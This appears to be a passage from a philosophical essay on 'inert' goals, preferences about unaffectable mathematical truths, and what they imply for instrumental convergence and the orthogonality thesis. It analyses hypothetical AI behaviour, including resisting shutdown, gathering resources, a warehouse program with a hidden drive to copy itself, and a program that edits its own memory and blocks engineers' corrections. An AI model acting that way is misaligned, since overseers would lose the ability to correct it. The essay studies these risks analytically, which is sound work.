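Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things, such as survival and resources, because these would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Sharadin reconstructs the argument about resources roughly as follows.

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to gather vast resources if and only if doing so promotes one of its goals.
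2. Gathering vast resources promotes almost any goal that such an agent might have.
3. So almost whatever its goals are, the agent has an instrumental reason to gather vast resources.

Sharadin rejects line 2 because a dollar is as good as a million for goals like buying a stick of gum, but still finds it very plausible that vast resources are better than none for almost any goal. The truth of G is an exception even to this, since its probability is 0.99 whether Vera owns a galaxy or nothing. Vera also has no reason to survive for the sake of this goal. Bostrom argues that agents have reason to survive because they can act later to make their goals more likely, but Vera can't do anything to make G more likely.

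Even a modest goal can lead to endless activity. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them and then keeps testing whether it has 32, gathering more resources for further tests. Each test is worth a little because the agent could correct any mistake it found. Vera has no such reason to keep checking G, because she could do nothing about an exception.

None of this refutes Bostrom because, as Sharadin notes, the thesis concerns a wide range of goals, and finding one that gives an agent no dangerous reasons is not enough. Such a goal is a stronger objection to an earlier version of the argument. Omohundro (2008) claims in *The Basic AI Drives* that certain drives will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless someone explicitly counteracts them. An agent that wants only that G be true would have no reason to develop these drives,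 so nobody would need to counteract them.

Most agents have several goals, however. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that defenders of the thesis must show that self-preservation serves an agent's whole set of goals, not just one of them. The set might also include respect for what humans want, which could conflict with staying switched on. An inert goal neither supports nor conflicts with any action. If Vera's other goals favour survival, she will try to survive whether or not G is true.

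The same holds for a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses. The theorem concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave the button alone or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thornley proves that, under six assumptions about the agent, it will reliably choose prevention if it prefers what it expects while running to what it expects after a shutdown. The truth of G adds the same value to both, so only Vera's other goals can make her prefer one to the other.

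### Goals chosen at random

How much inert goals matter to a claim about a "wide range" of goals depends on how we count goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* offers a precise method. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and lists the worlds that are possible for all she knows. Her desires assign each world a number, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy them better. Since we know nothing about her desires, Gallow treats the numbers as random draws. Each has the same expected value, is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and is independent of the others.

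Gallow does not discuss mathematics, but Sia presumably doesn't know whether G is true, so the list should include worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false. For Sia to care only about G, all the worlds where G is true would have to get the same number, and all the worlds where it is false would have to share a different one. Under Gallow's assumptions, the probability that any two given worlds get exactly the same number is zero, so a randomly chosen Sia will almost certainly care about other things too.

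We could instead add 1,000 to the value that each randomly chosen Sia assigns to every world where G is true. This breaks Gallow's assumption that every world has the same expected value, but it raises the expected utility of all her acts equally, so the probability that she makes any particular choice doesn't change.

Gallow finds that even a randomly chosen Sia is biased in three ways. She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that give her more choices later and, in many cases, acts that preserve her desires. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world given the act, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act that leads to one world for certain scores 1. An act with two equally likely results scores about 0.71. The expected utility of the second act is an average of two random utilities, so it is less likely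 to be extreme in either direction. When Sia has three or more options and Gallow draws the utilities from a normal distribution, the first act is therefore more likely to have the highest expected utility.

Uncertainty about G makes the outcome of every act slightly less certain. If G is independent of the other results, splitting each world into one where G is true and one where it is false multiplies every score by √(0.99² + 0.01²), or about 0.99, which lowers the scores to 0.99 and 0.70. Only their ratio affects what Sia is likely to choose, so the bias stays the same.

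It is less clear that drawing numbers for worlds is the right way to choose goals. Suppose an agent's goals are instead drawn randomly and independently from a list of statements, 90% of which nobody can influence. With one goal, the agent would have a 90% chance of having only inert goals. With ten goals, the chance would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and with fifty it would be about 0.5%. Most agents with many goals would therefore still have some reasons to act. How many would have dangerous reasons depends on the goals they can influence.

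### Deleting the preference

Bostrom argues that an agent normally has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. The argument assumes that the agent judges a change of goal by its current goal. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), an agent that wants paperclips considers switching its goal to preserving ecosystems. It asks which choice would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps its goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that an agent needs some criterion to compare two final goals.

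If Vera applies this test to G, the result is a tie, because G is 99% likely to be true whether she keeps her preference or deletes it. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* reports an argument that an intelligent agent fixated on maximising a utility function would never choose to alter it, since it would then stop maximising that utility. The argument holds for a goal like maximising paperclips, but not for G, because an agent that stops caring about G does not make G any less likely to be true.

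Even a tiny loss can break the tie. Bostrom lists storage costs among the reasons an agent might change its goals. If storing or processing part of a utility function takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that this part will ever make a difference, the agent has a reason to simplify its goals and may "trash" that part. Strictly, the comparison should also include how much is at stake. Suppose keeping each term in Vera's utility function loses her 0.02 units of the other things she values. One term is for G. Another gives 1,000 for calming the storm on the distant planet, and she thinks she could raise the chance of calm by half if she ever got the opportunity.

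| Term | Chance that it ever matters | Expected benefit of keeping it | Cost | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, some chance of a visit | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.02 | Keep it |
| Storm, almost no chance of a visit | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | Delete it |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | Delete it |

If the storm were worth a million units, she should keep that term in both cases. No value for G, however large, would give her a reason to keep the term for G. She should even accept a small payment to replace it with Felix's preference. She would lose nothing by her present standards, because the world will contain the same prime numbers either way.

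Vera wants G to be true, and she uses the total only to compare acts. An agent that instead wanted high totals in its own calculations would refuse to delete a term that adds 990 to every total, and it would be eager to raise the 1,000 to a billion.

Gallow's bias towards preserving desires also disappears in a simple case where the preference at stake is inert. Gallow imagines that Sia will later choose between two prizes, a and b, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose a. If she cares only about the prizes, changing her desires makes no difference when she already prefers a, but gets her the wrong prize when she prefers b. Keeping her desires is therefore never worse and sometimes better. Deleting an inert preference would not change which prize she chooses, so keeping it and deleting it are equally good.

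Vera can safely delete only the part of G's contribution to her utilities that adds the same amount to every act. The earlier Vera took a bet against G because an extra dollar was worth more to her if G was false. If she deleted everything about G from her utilities, she would refuse that bet and lose an expected gain of 0.48.

The result also depends on the agent's decision rule. When Vera follows the maxmin rule, she can use an even bet of 50 dollars against G to raise her worst case from 100 to 150. If she stopped caring about G, she would refuse the bet, because she would see only the risk of losing 50 dollars. By her present standards, deleting the preference would lower her worst case by 50 units, so she has a reason to keep it. When Vera follows the evidential rule and can expect to lose 99 units through the letter about G, she has a reason to delete the preference. If she heard of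 the scheme in advance and did so, she would refuse to pay, and G would be as likely as before.

An agent may have other reasons to keep an inert preference. Bostrom notes that an agent can have final goals about its own goals, such as wanting to be motivated by compassion. Vera might want to be someone who hopes that G is true, or she might enjoy hoping. She would have reason to keep the preference if these benefits outweighed the 0.02, but that reason would come from her other goals, not from the goal that G be true.

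### The timing problem

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve any of its goals. They distinguish taking suitable means to one's goals from choosing those goals for good reasons, and point out that the convergence thesis concerns only the first. They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to a goal the agent has.

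Suppose a program wants to keep a greenhouse warm all winter but deletes this goal in October. When the plants freeze in January, the program no longer wants to keep them warm. But it still had the goal when it decided to delete it, and deleting it made the plants much more likely to freeze. If having a goal includes judging one's present options by it, the program seems to have made a mistake in October.

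The case for deleting a preference about G does not depend on who is right about this. Southan and colleagues have to explain why an agent may abandon a goal even when this makes the goal less likely to be achieved, whereas G stays exactly as likely when Vera deletes her preference. Their conclusion is also weaker. They argue only that abandoning a goal need not be irrational, but Vera has a positive reason to delete her preference because doing so frees storage.

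### An agent with only inert goals

The memory that stores the preference matters to Vera because she could use it for something else she values. Suppose instead that she cares only about G. Every act is then worth 990 to her. She has no reason to delete the preference, because she has no use for the freed memory, and no reason to keep it. She also has no reason to prevent a shutdown or to help with one. Gallow notes that an agent that desired all worlds equally would find every act equally rational. Vera strongly prefers some worlds to others, but her acts still tie because none of them makes the worlds she prefers more likely.

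If no action can affect an agent's final goal, what the agent does will depend on how its program breaks ties. It might choose the first act in alphabetical order, or it might choose at random. If some of its possible acts were dangerous, it could do great damage by accident, even though it has no reason to seize resources.

A second goal would break the ties between Vera's options, however little she cared about it. If she also valued each paperclip at one billionth of a unit, she would act exactly like an agent that wanted only paperclips. She would have all the usual reasons to survive and gather resources, and she would delete her preference about G to free memory for making paperclips. Someone who looked only at the numbers in her utility function could easily think she cared mainly about arithmetic.

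A small doubt about whether G is inert could have a similar effect. Suppose she thought there was a one-in-a-trillion chance that someone with enough resources could make G true. With no other goals, she would have a reason to survive, gather those resources and keep her preference, unless she thought the attempt was just as likely to make G false. An agent with ordinary goals would have more reason to pursue those instead. The doubt makes as little sense as believing in the button that makes G true, but a real machine might have it.

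An agent that wants to prove G, rather than just wanting G to be true, has these reasons even without any such doubt. Wikipedia gives the example of a program that might try to turn the Earth into computers because its only goal is to solve a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose that a proof of G would be worth 1,000 units to an agent, and that doubling its computing power would raise its chance of finding one from 1% to 2%. The extra computers would be worth 10 units to it. It would also have a reason to keep its goal, because it would be less likely to find a proof if it stopped looking. An engineer trying to build an agent with an inert goal could easily build this one by mistake, for example by rewarding a program whenever a proof checker accepts its proof of G.

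## Whether inert preferences are exceptions to the orthogonality thesis

Suppose the engineer avoids that mistake and writes a program whose utility function depends only on whether G is true. If the program really has this goal, it is another of the strange agents that the orthogonality thesis allows. If no program could have the goal, the thesis seems to have an exception. Defenders of the thesis have worded it in several ways, and the wording affects whether this case counts as an exception.

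### What the thesis claims

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as two axes along which possible agents can vary freely, and says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He mentions three limits. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for very complex goals. An agent's motivations may need to be functionally integrated with its decision processes before it counts as having them. An intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, might not stay intelligent for long.

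Bostrom called these limits weak in 2012, but *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) points out that the version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* leaves out that word. The post argues that the limits, taken strictly, defeat the thesis because they rule out vast numbers of combinations. It still accepts that possible minds could have far more varied goals than we would guess from knowing people and animals.

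In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. His counterexamples include the goals of being an idiot and of impressing people who want one to be an idiot. He defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any final goals that are not too complex and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. G meets both conditions, since it takes one sentence to state and is only about numbers. Armstrong also excludes goals that take an agent five years to check each time, and checking whether G is true might take forever. But Vera never has to check, because a credence of 0.99 is enough for her to evaluate any act.

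Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work about AI alignment, distinguishes two forms of the thesis. The weak form is that if a goal is tractable (roughly, one could work out how to achieve it), then some possible agent optimises it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal requires. Both forms are about agents that pursue or optimise a goal, and nobody can pursue the truth of G, so on this wording inert goals are outside the thesis.

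### An argument that G is an exception

Bostrom's wording is easier to challenge, because it is about which goals an agent could have, whether or not the agent can pursue them.

1. The thesis covers every final goal that anyone can state.
2. The truth of G is a final goal that anyone can state, and it is inert.
3. No agent can have an inert goal.
4. So the thesis fails for at least one final goal.

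Some writers begin from something like line 1. Sharadin, for instance, supposes that nothing restricts in principle what an intelligent agent's goals can be about. But line 1 leaves out Bostrom's qualification "more or less". According to *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, this qualification shows that he meant to indicate what is typically possible, not to state a rule without exceptions. A single exception would then be compatible with the thesis. However, if the truth of G is an exception, so is the truth of each of the infinitely many other mathematical statements that no act affects.

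A behaviourist would accept line 3, and so would a dispositional theorist who rejects the button test. Bostrom's remark about functional integration supports line 3 only if integration requires that a motivation be able to change some decision. Without that requirement, Vera's goal counts as integrated, because her program adds 1,000 for the truth of G in every evaluation it makes. Bostrom does not state the requirement. He mentions integration because it takes memory and processing power, and Vera's program can have plenty of both.

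Armstrong argues that it is extraordinary to claim that no efficient agent could have a particular goal. The claim implies, for example, that a human society with huge resources and a million years to work on the problem would fail to design such an agent. This is hard to believe if the goal is to make paperclips, but a behaviourist can easily accept it about G. On this view, the engineers would fail just as they would fail to build a chair with two centres of gravity, because nothing they built would count as success.

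One of Armstrong's arguments for his own view also fails for inert preferences. He imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that designs a smaller agent, one that could exist in our world, to accomplish its goal as effectively as possible. If the goal is to make paperclips, the smaller agent will be a clever paperclip maker. If the goal is for G to be true, every design is equally effective, so the designer has no reason to make the smaller agent intelligent or to give it the goal. The argument therefore doesn't show that an intelligent agent with this goal is possible, though one may still be.

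### Whether the exception would matter

Even if line 3 is correct, it may not matter much to Bostrom. If no agent can have a certain goal, we learn nothing about whether an agent has that goal by learning how intelligent it is. The goal of being stupid is different, because intelligent agents in particular would have trouble combining it with their intelligence.

This reply excludes inert goals from the thesis, which can be risky. Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, notes that defenders of the thesis already exclude circular preferences like Maurice's. If they also exclude every goal that turns out to be impossible for powerful agents, the thesis becomes a tautology. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that every argument he knew of that relies on orthogonality still works without circular preferences, since a friendly agent and a paperclip maximiser would both still be possible.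 Those arguments also work without inert goals. One can also define inert goals without mentioning intelligence, as goals that make no difference to any choice. Excluding them therefore does not make the thesis trivial, because it could still turn out that no very intelligent agent can want paperclips.

The button raises the more awkward possibility that a preference about G is dormant in a person but inert in a perfect reasoner. If so, and if line 3 is correct, the person can want G to be true and the perfect reasoner can't. Very simple agents can't want it either, because they have no concept of a prime number. The post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* gives the similar example of a worm with 302 neurons, which seems to have the goal of avoiding extreme temperatures but could not have the goal of getting a job, because it has no concept of a job.

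| Final goal | A worm | A person | A perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid extreme heat | possible | possible | possible |
| G to be true, if inert goals are possible | impossible | possible | possible |
| G to be true, if inert goals are impossible | impossible | possible | impossible |

Bostrom can accept the worm's limits, since he allows that some goals are too complex for very simple agents. The last entry is more of a problem, because better reasoning would make a simple goal impossible. The thesis is about possible agents, so it doesn't help to reply that no real agent reasons perfectly. It seems better to reject line 3, which has a consequence that is hard to believe. If a person's reasoning slowly improved until nobody could fool them about the button, line 3 implies that they would stop wanting G to be true, even if they ranked the two outcomes as before and a counterexample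 would upset them just as much.

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor points out that the orthogonality thesis needs an idea of values that also applies to agents of low intelligence. These agents cannot maximise expected utility, because that takes far too much computation in a complex world. Vera's goal is a term in an expected utility calculation, so a simpler agent would have to want G in some other way, perhaps by being disposed to feel glad about it. Anyone who holds that agents of different intelligence can have the same goal therefore needs to explain what makes it the same.

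### If inert goals are possible

If line 3 is false, the thesis is very easy to prove for inert goals. We can take any agent that maximises expected utility by the causal method and add 1,000 to its utilities wherever G is true. The agent will predict, plan and choose exactly as before, so it will be exactly as intelligent. The thesis is harder to defend for a paperclip maximiser, because we have to show that wanting paperclips would not interfere with the agent's thinking.

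Arbital's test of whether a goal is tractable is whether we could work out how to achieve it if aliens offered us an enormous reward for doing so. For paperclips, we would estimate how many each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number. If the reward were for G being true, all plans would be equally good, so we would find a best plan at once, but we could not say whether it would earn the reward, because nobody knows whether G is true.

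Arbital also gives the example of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, a self-contradictory goal that we could not achieve for any payment. Either Vera's goal or Felix's is just as impossible, but nobody knows which, and an engineer would find their two programs equally easy to write.

If the orthogonality thesis covers inert goals, we still can't use it to predict how agents with those goals will behave. Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will do. If its designers succeeded in giving it a particular goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal. If it was made by copying a human mind, it may have that person's motivations. If we know neither, we can look for instrumental reasons it would have under almost any goal. Knowing that a program wants G to be true does not help with the first or the third. The second might help a little if the program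 were copied from a human, since it might inherit that person's daydreams.

Bostrom also discusses a man, invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who does not care about any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Bostrom argues that such a man could be highly intelligent even if his preference is irrational. The preference is easy to detect, because he would book an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid slight pain on a Wednesday. Vera's goal could be just as compatible with intelligence, but her choices would never reveal it.

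### Intelligence without a use

Intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a skill, and an agent can have a skill that it never uses. So a program that cared only about G could be superintelligent, though it would have no reason to stay that way. Bostrom argues that agents usually have a reason to become more intelligent, because this helps them achieve their goals, but that they may prefer to be less intelligent if intelligence uses too many resources. He mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. If the program also cared slightly about saving electricity, it might similarly switch off most of its planning.

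Other definitions of intelligence are based on success. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats this as one of the main general definitions. In their framework, an environment responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, and the total reward cannot be more than 1. The agent's intelligence is

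Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over all environments a program can describe.

Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 if G is true and 0 if G is false. Nobody knows which reward it gives, but every agent gets the same one, even an agent that does nothing. If the environment's complexity K is 5, it adds either 1/32 or 0 to every agent's score, so it cannot make one agent more intelligent than another. Legg and Hutter describe a similar case, a very complicated environment that always gives the maximum reward. An agent could do perfectly there even if it couldn't predict what it would observe.

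The definition causes more trouble for an agent that cares only about G. Legg and Hutter test every agent by how much reward it collects, and this agent has no interest in reward. If it chooses at random, it will get the same low score as their random agent, which they rank below every agent except those that are trying to do badly. So on their definition, an agent with an inert goal can be highly intelligent if it also wants reward, but not if it chooses at random. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and would have no practical consequences.

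Armstrong's criterion is whether an agent can effectively achieve its own goals in general situations. This does not help either, because if G is true, a thermostat with Vera's goal would achieve it as effectively as a superintelligence.

### Deletion by agents that edit themselves

Even if every combination of intelligence and inert goals is possible, some combinations might be rarer than others. An agent has a reason to delete an inert preference if storing it uses any resources, and more intelligent agents will probably be better at recognising which of their preferences are inert. Among agents that can edit themselves, the most intelligent might therefore have the fewest inert preferences.

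*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* describes an AI that wants to accomplish one thing if "Goldbach's twin prime conjecture" (a name that combines two different conjectures) is true and something else if it is false. This goal is not inert, because the AI's credence in the conjecture affects what it does. If the AI proved or disproved the conjecture, part of its utility function would become irrelevant, and it might delete that part to save memory. Vera would not need a proof before deleting her term for G, since that term is already irrelevant to her choices.

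The paper also distinguishes two readings of the thesis. On the stronger reading, more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weaker reading, they only have to be able to go together in some environment. Deletion is at most a problem for the stronger reading, because in an environment where storing a preference takes no resources, even the most intelligent agent has no reason to delete a preference about G.

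### Selection

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. It argues that we shouldn't expect realistic training, self-modification and competition to produce one, because a goal like making paperclips is hard to keep. The agent has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, resist changes that would make its motivations more adaptive, and compete with rivals that aim more directly at power. The essay concludes that selection favours agents that value intelligence itself.

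An agent that cared only about G would do badly in this competition, because it would have no reason to compete. But suppose two agents both want to become more intelligent, and one of them also wants G to be true. They make the same choices, so selection that depends only on their choices cannot favour either of them. The second agent needs only a little extra memory to store its goal about G, and it does not need to revise that goal when physics changes, because new physics will not change which numbers are prime.

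The memory could matter in the long run. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of programs with and without a term for G, and those with the term leave 0.1% fewer copies each generation. After 1,000 generations, about 27% would still have the term, and after 5,000, fewer than 1% would. However, programs that want G to be false would disappear at the same rate as programs that want it to be true, because the disadvantage comes from storing the term, whatever its content.

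Selection could also spread an inert preference along with something useful. *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* distinguishes an agent's revealed goals, which an observer infers from what the agent reliably propagates or preserves, from its internal goals, which the agent represents in its own model of the world. Animals, for example, reliably spread their genes, but they want things like food and safety. Internal goals arise because they serve the revealed ones, and they can extend to things the agent will never affect. If a love of rules without exceptions made agents better at finding useful patterns, selection might favour it, and a hope that G is true could come with it.

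*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence cannot be free of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If so, intelligent agents might hope that G is true more often than they hope it is false, even though this hope never helped any of them. Intelligence would then be correlated with an inert goal, but the correlation would not rule out any combination of intelligence and goals.

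Other agents could even select for the preference directly if they could read it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* considers AIs that can partly observe each other's utility functions and treat each other accordingly. If most of them would trade only with agents that want G to be true, Vera would prosper and Felix would not, even if the two behaved identically. Felix would then have a reason to adopt Vera's preference, and he would lose nothing by his present standards if he did.

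People who train AI systems usually have to rely on behaviour. They can reward a model for proving G or for saying that it hopes G is true, but a reward for the truth of G would be the same whatever the model did. Arbital reports the researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that only some goals may be stable in powerful AI systems, perhaps because retraining can adequately supervise only goals about the system's own sensory data. If so, retraining could adequately supervise a goal of receiving a message that announces a proof of G, but not a preference for G to be true.

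### Goals that matter for AI risk

Arguments that AI could be dangerous do not depend on whether inert goals are possible. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains how one such argument uses the orthogonality thesis. Making an AI very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. If agents with most possible final goals also tend to seek power, the developers should not be extremely confident before deploying the AI that it won't seek power. The argument concerns goals like making paperclips, which power would help an agent achieve, so it would make little difference if no agent could have the truth of G as a goal.

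*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that the argument needs many agents to be likely to pursue power, which is harder to establish than that power would help many agents achieve their goals. Power would not even help an agent that wanted only G to be true. An AI company would also have little use for such an agent, since it would have no reason to do any work.

Dormant preferences are much more important than inert ones. Suppose a program that manages a warehouse prefers that there be as many copies of itself as possible, but has never had access to another computer. So far it has behaved exactly like a program whose only preference is to send out orders on time. If someone connected it to the internet, it would behave very differently. Testers might discover the preference by giving the program what looks like internet access in a controlled setting. No such test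 would reveal a preference about G in a perfect reasoner that maximises expected utility by the causal method.

If engineers found a term for G in the warehouse program, they would still need to work out what the term responds to. It might respond to the program's credence in G rather than to whether G is true. The program could then satisfy its preference by editing its own memory to become certain of G, and it would have a reason to stop the engineers from correcting the mistake.
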